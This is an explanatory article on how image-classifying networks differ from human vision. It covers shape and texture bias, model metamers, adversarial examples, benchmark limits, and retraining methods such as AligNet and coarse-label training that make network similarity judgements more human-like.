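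Image generators can match people's shape bias. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, into classifiers. They added noise to each test image, had the model remove it once for each category name, and chose the name that gave the reconstruction closest to the original. Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93%, and Parti, a generator that builds images piece by piece, 92%. Individual people scored between 92% and 99%.

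The noise may explain much of this, because it hides fine texture before broad outlines. When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and it reached 78% when the test images were noisy too. Another possible cause is learning to model whole images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studied networks trained partly to classify and partly to generate. Their shape bias rose steadily with the weight given to generation, reaching nearly 70% in the best network.

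A network with a human-like score can also answer differently from people on individual images. Imagen's mistakes matched people's more closely than any other tested model's did, but people's mistakes matched one another's much more closely. The score can change even if the image network stays the same. CLIP's shape bias was 80% when Jaini and colleagues used one description for each category, and 57% when they used 80 descriptions for each.

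Newer vision-language models still differ from people in how they use other cues. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the blurred form of one object with the fine detail of another. People chose the blurred object 79.5% of the time, while the four models reported in detail chose it 42% to 60% of the time. When the researchers wrote the name of one object over a picture of another, people chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 56.7% and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%.

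They then repeated the tests with prompts that named the cue to use. Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 98.7% of the time, so it could already read the word in the earlier tests. But when the prompt asked for the blurred object, the model chose it only 56.5% of the time, up from 44.1%. The image encoder passed on little easily readable information about several of the cues for which prompting helped little. A default preference for one cue can therefore mean that a model has information about both and favours one, or that it has little information about the other. Repeating the test with a direct instruction helps distinguish these cases.

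### Texture in the visual cortex

People classify objects by shape, but parts of the brain respond more like the early classifiers. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage in the brain's processing of objects. The objects shown varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The neural responses grouped images by texture more than by shape, about as strongly as artificial networks did.

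Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner found something similar in people. They compared photographs of objects with synthetic images that contained the same features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the intact object, but responses in their visual cortex barely differed between the intact and scrambled versions. In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) proposes that the visual cortex extracts a complex set of features, which attention and the task then select and combine.

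The texture-like account may not fit all areas equally well. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and another that tends to produce objects. Further along the visual pathway, the results increasingly favoured the object generator. The generators differ in other ways too, so the study can't show which property of the images the neurons preferred.

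Given these findings, a network's features may resemble those in the visual cortex even if its answers in the cue-conflict test differ from people's, because people may process the features further before answering. The test compares only final answers, so it can't show at which stage the difference arises.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Cue conflict tests only cues that a researcher has thought of. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, use a method that needs no such guess. They choose a photograph and a layer of a network, start from random noise, and repeatedly change the pixels to reduce

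‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, x is the changing image, and a gives the layer's responses. Once the two sets of responses are nearly identical, x is a model metamer of the photograph. The name comes from research on perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

A metamer is an image computed to reproduce a layer's response to a real photograph. Later layers receive only what that layer passes on, so their responses match too, and the network gives both images the same label. Feature visualisation instead usually searches for an image that produces the strongest possible response. Feather and colleagues leave out the penalties that make computed images look natural, because these would hide the differences that the network ignores.

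People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6% of the time. They could recognise metamers from the early layers, which keep most of the information in an image. Recognition declined in later layers and was close to chance in the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard networks tested, and results were similar for networks trained without labels. Training on stylised images didn't make the metamers more recognisable, so texture bias doesn't explain why people failed to recognise them.

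A network's category of dogs can therefore include images that no person would call a dog. Metamers are stronger evidence of this than a confident label for an image of noise, since a standard classifier has to give every image some label. A metamer also matches the dog photograph internally, so later layers can't separate the two. But the test doesn't show that the network uses the wrong features to recognise ordinary dogs. Feather and colleagues point out that the brain may contain the same representation, as long as it also has others that support recognition.

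Networks often fail to recognise each other's metamers because they can ignore different information in an image. Suppose the pixels in photographs came in side-by-side pairs of equal brightness. One network could use only the left pixel in each pair and another only the right, and they would classify photographs equally well. A metamer for the first network would have the correct left pixels, but its right pixels could keep their random starting values, so the second network would receive only noise.

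Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people were better at recognising the metamers that other networks also recognised. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from something that all networks share and people lack. People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can compute a metamer for a person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because some changes to training or design made the metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks.

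*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method switches between several networks every few iterations, so the image has to match the photograph in all of them. Metamers made this way could be recognisable even when they came from late layers. In the pixel example, an image that matched the photograph in both networks would need the correct left and right pixels.

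The search method also affects which images turn up. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from a photograph but produce a similar response. The images it found for the late layers of standard networks differed more from the photographs than metamers did, yet other networks recognised them far more often. The images that produce similar responses in a network can therefore include recognisable variations as well as noise, so a noisy metamer shows how far the category extends but not what its typical members look like.

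### Small changes that alter the answer

The tiny changes in an adversarial example can alter a network's answer because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker can raise every value with a positive weight by one brightness level out of 255 and lower the others by one, which adds 150.5 to the difference between the scores. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the difference by only about 0.4.

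This explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not whether the change carries information about the object's category. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it often does, because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category but that people don't use.

In one experiment, researchers slightly altered small photographs of ten kinds of object so that a trained network misclassified them, then changed the labels to match the network's answers. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

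In a harder version, all images in a category received the same wrong label, so the visible features of dogs, for instance, now always appeared with a label other than "dog". The new network still classified 44% of ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned patterns in the alterations that also occur in real photographs of the target categories.

This is evidence that a network's category can depend on real patterns that people would not accept as part of the object. But in a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Some attacks may therefore exploit errors in one network rather than useful patterns.

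### Whether people respond to the same patterns

People may be somewhat sensitive to such patterns. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had misled networks and asked them to guess the machine's label from a set of options. People chose the machine's label more often than chance. Many of these images had visible patterns, though, and people can guess which label a pattern resembles without thinking the image shows that object. *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found weaker and more variable agreement between people and networks, which depended on the images and the answer options.

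In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much smaller changes and asked people for their own judgement rather than a guess at a machine's answer. They might alter one copy of a photograph to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat and another to make them more likely to classify it as a truck, then ask people which copy looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels out of 255.

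This suggests that human vision is weakly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use. But people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and a slight preference for one is very different from classifying a picture of a vase as a cat.

### Whether overlapping features explain the errors

Another explanation for why adversarial attacks work is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from an embedding of 512 numbers. Ordinary photographs activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate them in combinations that photographs never produce.

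Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. If an attacker activates each of these features at a strength of 0.1, the reading for "cat" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A cat feature at full strength would raise it by the same amount, but the image contains no cat feature.

In small artificial networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference between features in non-robust models as in robust ones. Adversarial inputs activated many interfering features in the non-robust models, but in the robust models they activated about as few features as ordinary inputs did. Elhage's team is hesitant about how much of this vulnerability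 superposition causes in real networks, because other explanations are plausible.

If an attack adds patterns that predict cats, the network's category includes cues that people leave out. If it only causes interference, the network may have an ordinary cat feature that it reads inaccurately. The experiment with altered labels is evidence that at least some attacks add predictive patterns, because the new network learned something that worked on unaltered photographs. Superposition could still contribute to the same attacks, and different networks might share some overlaps between features. To distinguish the two explanations, investigators would need to trace which features an attack activates, then check whether those features predict the target category in ordinary photographs.

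### Whether benchmark scores hide these differences

Networks that fail these tests can still predict brain activity and human judgements well. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have given such predictions too much weight. Most benchmarks use ordinary photographs, in which many properties occur together. If objects with similar shapes also tend to have similar textures, a network that uses texture could predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test networks with controlled experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do with people.

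The metamer results give this argument some support. Five of the networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, but people could not recognise their late-layer metamers. Across 26 networks, benchmark scores for four visual areas had no statistically significant correlation with how well people recognised the metamers. However, the scores were all fairly similar, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

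Defenders of network models replied in commentaries published with the article. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that progress requires models that can process any image and a common way to evaluate them. On this view, researchers should keep the benchmarks and add revealing experiments to them. Tal Golan and colleagues described neural networks as a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain. If one network fails, that then counts against the hypothesis it expresses but not against the whole approach.

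Controlled tests also need to be used alongside benchmarks. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass the metamer test without being able to recognise anything. Only the original photograph would match the model's responses, so people would recognise all of its metamers.

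## Retraining the network to find what causes the differences

Tests on a trained network can show that its categories differ from people's, but not why. To look for a cause, researchers change part of the training, such as the labels, images or objective, and measure the difference again. If the retrained network agrees much better with people and has the same architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), then the architecture did not make the difference inevitable.

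It is hard to infer what caused a difference from a change in training that removes it, because the change may not have reversed the cause. Glasses, for example, correct short sight, but a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. Retraining experiments are therefore most informative when they change one thing at a time or include controls that show which change mattered. Earlier work retrained networks to rely more on shape, while three recent studies tried to change how networks arrange their categories.

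### Training on imitated human choices

Most people who see a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out. According to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. Training a network on human odd-one-out choices could help correct this, but the millions of choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 photographs, so large networks trained directly on them overfit and lose much of what they had learned.

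Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, avoid this problem with a method called AligNet, which appeared in Nature in November 2025. They began with a large SigLIP encoder, left its weights unchanged, and learned only a transformation of its embedding h:

h′ = Wh + c

W is a matrix of 1,152 by 1,152 numbers and c is a list of constants. The researchers fitted both so that the similarities between transformed embeddings predicted how likely people were to choose each answer. A penalty kept W close to a matrix that only rescales the embedding, which helps preserve each image's near neighbours. The transformed encoder, called the teacher, matched 61.7% of human choices in THINGS, up from 44.2% and not far below the noise ceiling.

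The researchers then used the teacher to label 10 million new triplets of ImageNet photographs. To make these triplets, they clustered the photographs by their teacher embeddings, then drew two from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar.

In the last step, called distillation, other networks (the students) learned to reproduce these probabilities. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the teacher's probabilities and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the student's, the loss for one triplet is

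t₁ log(t₁/s₁) + t₂ log(t₂/s₂) + t₃ log(t₃/s₃)

Suppose the teacher gives the fox and the cat a probability of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.15 and 0.05, while the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is 0.36, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their starting values so that the student retains its earlier abilities.

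### Agreement at three levels

To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Five people judged each triplet of photographs. In coarse triplets, the photographs come from three different categories. In fine triplets, all three come from the same category. In class-boundary triplets, two come from one category and the third from another.

The table shows how often each network chose the same odd one out as the majority of people, before and after AligNet training. All five students are vision transformers. The last row shows how often people agreed with one another.

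| Network | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ImageNet classifier | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43% → 66% | 49% → 60% | 70% → 93% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
| DINOv1, trained without labels | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
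| People | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The ImageNet classifier was already excellent at class boundaries but barely better than guessing on coarse triplets. This fits its training, which rewarded it for keeping each class separate from the other 999 but not for placing a lizard closer to a dog than to a leaf. *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports an improvement of up to 93.5% on coarse judgements. That figure is the relative gain for this classifier, which rose from 35% to 69%, and the other networks gained less.

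All the retrained networks scored above the human figure on coarse triplets, but this doesn't mean they understand the categories better than people do. The human figure is how often one person's answer matches the majority of the other four, and individuals often give minority answers. A network can score higher by always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 70% of people would choose one image in a triplet and 30% another. A network that always chooses the popular image matches the majority of five people 84% of the time, while a person from the same population matches the majority of four others only 61% of the time, if ties are broken at random. Human agreement is therefore not an upper limit for a network, and a coarse score of 69% may still leave room for improvement.

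The student networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. For coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

Retraining changed the arrangement of the embeddings in line with these scores. Before retraining, a smaller ImageNet classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals. In general, photographs from the same basic category moved closer together, while those from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, moved further apart.

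### What the human choices contributed

AligNet training also helped networks with tasks other than judging similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's embeddings, using one labelled photograph per class. Retraining the networks raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also helped when the training and test images showed different kinds of the same thing, such as Dalmatians in training and poodles in the test. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Results were mixed for corrupted images and artistic renditions, where SigLIP did slightly worse after retraining.

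In a control, the researchers used the original SigLIP encoder as the teacher, without fitting it to human judgements. The students still gained much of the same improvement in learning from one example, so the human choices weren't the main source of the gains. Students trained with the human-aligned teacher did better than those in the control in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, but usually only slightly.

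The control also shows that the human choices mattered much more for some networks' coarse scores than for others. With the unaligned teacher, which used no human choices, the large ImageNet classifier rose from 35% to 58%, about two thirds of its total gain. This part of the gain could have come from SigLIP's broader knowledge and from the way the researchers built the triplets. DINOv2 fell from 57% to 49% with the unaligned teacher and reached 69% only with the aligned one.

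In a simpler intervention, the researchers left each network unchanged and fitted only a matrix and constants to transform its finished embedding, as they had done for the teacher. SigLIP's coarse score rose to 68%, almost the same as with full retraining, but the large classifier's rose only to 42%. As in the repair of CLIP's binding, a linear transformation can't add information, so SigLIP's embedding must already have contained most of the information needed for human-like answers, but weighted differently. In the classifier, that information was either missing or in a form that a linear transformation couldn't extract.

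### Training with only a few broad classes

Changing the labels is another way to change the arrangement. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs but used between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000.

To make the new labels, they ran the photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the principal components of its embeddings. They then split the photographs into two classes at the median of the first component. Splitting at the median of the second component as well gave four classes, a third split gave eight, and six splits gave 64. With three splits, for example, one class contained the photographs above the median on the first and third components but below it on the second.

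The main experiments used a fairly small convolutional network, similar to AlexNet. Only the labels and the size of the final layer changed between versions, while the photographs, training settings and rest of the architecture stayed the same. Mehta and Bonner then used representational similarity analysis to compare each network with human similarity judgements from THINGS.

Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP agreed with people more closely than networks trained on 1,000 classes did, for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object. Their agreement was also closer than that of any pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. That comparison did not include AligNet's students, and the researchers did not test whether these differences from the pretrained networks were statistically significant. Networks trained with coarse labels on about 1% of the photographs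 still agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them. The overall pattern also held for a ResNet-50, a newer convolutional design and a vision transformer.

One possible reason is that training with eight classes mainly rewards broad distinctions. Most THINGS triplets also test broad distinctions, so networks that make them well score higher on the benchmark. But coarse training does more than remove fine detail. When the researchers reduced the 1,000-class network's embeddings to their leading components, the embeddings still agreed less with human judgments than a coarsely trained network's did.

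How the broad classes are chosen also matters, not just how few there are. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs into classes by the principal components of their raw pixels, the networks trained on those classes matched activity in high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

### Whether the coarse labels contain human knowledge

One objection is that CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its components may pass human knowledge to the new network. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information per photograph, but Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that this doesn't limit the knowledge used to draw the boundaries between labels.

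The labels don't have to come from a trained network. One experiment used eight classes defined by hand, according to whether something is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. The resulting network agreed with human similarity judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, though slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP's eight classes. Networks trained on ten or more classes from the WordNet hierarchy also agreed with human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did.

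These experiments address the concern about pretrained networks but not the one about human knowledge, because people devised both sets of labels. The DINOv3 results are better evidence on the second concern because DINOv3 learned from images without labels. Training on classes derived from DINOv3 also produced closer agreement with people than training on the 1,000 original classes, as long as there were at least eight derived classes.

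Each broad class in the hand-made and WordNet labels is a group of ImageNet classes, so a photograph's original label determines its broad one. The 1,000-class network therefore received all the information in the broad labels and more, yet it agreed less with people. The difference must come from what the objective rewards, not from missing information.

### Learning to learn new categories

People also have to learn new categories from a few examples. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a network to do this makes its embeddings more human-like. Meta-learning means training a system to get better at learning new tasks.

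The researchers took 7,251 entries from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP and turned each into a task. One entry might respond to small animals and another to fabric items. In each round of training, the system saw up to 120 photographs for one task, one at a time, without being told what the task was. It had to predict whether the entry responded to each photograph and how strongly, and then received the correct answer. To succeed, it had to work out the task from earlier answers.

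The system received its embeddings from one of four encoders, whose weights stayed fixed. It first multiplied each embedding by a learned matrix, then passed the result to a small transformer that made the predictions. After training, Demircan and colleagues tested the multiplied embeddings without the transformer. They used no human judgements in training.

The new embeddings predicted human choices in THINGS better than the old ones for all four encoders. They also did better at every level of the Levels test, except that CLIP did not clearly improve when all three photographs came from the same category. In a separate experiment, people learned hidden rules, such as whether an object belonged in a kitchen. A simple learning program predicted their choices better from the new embeddings than from the old ones. When people had to learn which objects earned higher rewards, predictions improved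 for only two of the four encoders.

As a control, the researchers trained a system on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer which task it was doing. Its embeddings usually matched people less well. This suggests that learning to learn improved the match beyond what exposure to the concepts in the tasks did.

Demircan and colleagues also tried tasks based on textures and parts, and tasks based on CLIP's original units. Both usually gave less human-like embeddings, which they attribute to the kind of task. But there were only 499 texture and part tasks and 768 original-unit tasks, compared with 7,251 tasks in the main experiment, so the smaller variety could also explain the result. The tasks also inherit CLIP's concepts, as the researchers acknowledge, so human captions still influenced the training indirectly.

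### What the three studies imply about the cause

All three studies improved agreement with people without changing the network's architecture, so these architectures don't prevent a human-like arrangement of broad categories. An architecture can still make some arrangements easier to learn than others.

Mehta and Bonner's experiments give the clearest evidence about the cause, because their networks differed only in their labels. For classifiers, much of the disagreement seems to arise because training rewards separating many narrow classes but gives little reward for arranging them in broader groups. AligNet adds those groups through its triplets and the teacher's answers. Meta-learning may have a similar effect, because many of its tasks group things by broad properties.

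This explanation fits SigLIP and CLIP less well. They never trained on 1,000 fixed classes, but a linear transformation still improved their agreement with people. Their main problem seems to be how much weight each property has in the embedding. Training to match images with captions may give too much weight to details that distinguish one caption from another, though none of the three studies tested this directly.

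The studies also don't show how people acquire their categories. Three different procedures improved agreement, and children may use none of them.

### Whether the networks only copy the answers

A network could learn to give human answers without having human concepts. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show that fitting can easily hide differences between networks. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models so that it predicted human choices in THINGS. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial choices, fitted all 20 original models to these, and checked which predicted new artificial choices best. Even with millions of choices, the model that had generated the data made the best predictions less than 80% of the time. So the model that predicts human choices best after such fitting may not be the one whose original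 embeddings are most like people's.

This problem applies directly to AligNet's teacher, and the students learned from the teacher. It applies less to the coarsely trained networks, because Mehta and Bonner fitted nothing to human data before comparing the networks with people.

AligNet's students agreed with new people about new photographs, so they had learned more than a list of answers. In one experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two versions of a student, one that had learned from the aligned teacher and one that had learned from the unaligned teacher. They chose pairs of photographs from the same category on which the two versions disagreed most about similarity. They then asked 49 people how similar the photographs in each pair were in content, ignoring superficial features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned student's similarities and −0.12 with the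 other student's. These figures don't describe ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose pairs on which the students disagreed.

A network can judge similarity much as people do and still lack other human abilities. A network trained from scratch on AligNet's triplets matched human choices in THINGS almost as well as the pretrained students did. But with only one labelled example of each ImageNet class, its accuracy was about 27%, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP network of the same size.

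The coarsely trained networks show even more clearly that a network can arrange objects by similarity much as people do and still have composite categories as its outputs. CLIP's second principal component has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other, so some of the eight classes probably group things that people would not put in one category.

Colin and colleagues provide some evidence that models' agreement with people extends beyond their answers to their features. Models that agreed better with people about broad similarities also had features that people found easier to understand. This was a correlation among only a few models, so it doesn't show that retraining makes features easier to understand.

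Researchers could test more directly whether retraining changes what a category includes. If a network groups dumbbells partly by the arms that lift them, AligNet's triplets may not correct this, because two photographs of a lifted dumbbell are similar in both the dumbbell and the arm. Researchers could test the network on dumbbells and arms separately, before and after retraining.

### What happens to fine distinctions

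AligNet improved broad distinctions much more than fine ones. The THINGS choices include only one photograph of each kind of object, so they contain no direct information about how people compare two photographs of the same kind. Most students still improved on fine triplets, but DINOv1, which was already the best at them, did not change.

Fitting only a linear transformation was riskier. It lowered DINOv1's score on fine triplets from 63% to 61% and a small ImageNet classifier's score from 51% to 43%. Researchers who use such a transformation to make a network more human-like should therefore test fine distinctions separately.

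The disadvantage is probably greater for networks trained on only a few classes. The eight-class objective does not reward a network for distinguishing a husky from a malamute if both have the same label. Broad labels had a similar disadvantage in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues.

Mehta and Bonner accept that recognizing fine distinctions needs further learning, and suggest training on broad classes first and narrow ones later. The second stage could undo some of the improvement, since training on 1,000 classes produced the less human-like arrangement. Measuring agreement at all three levels throughout training would show whether a network can learn fine distinctions without losing the broad ones.
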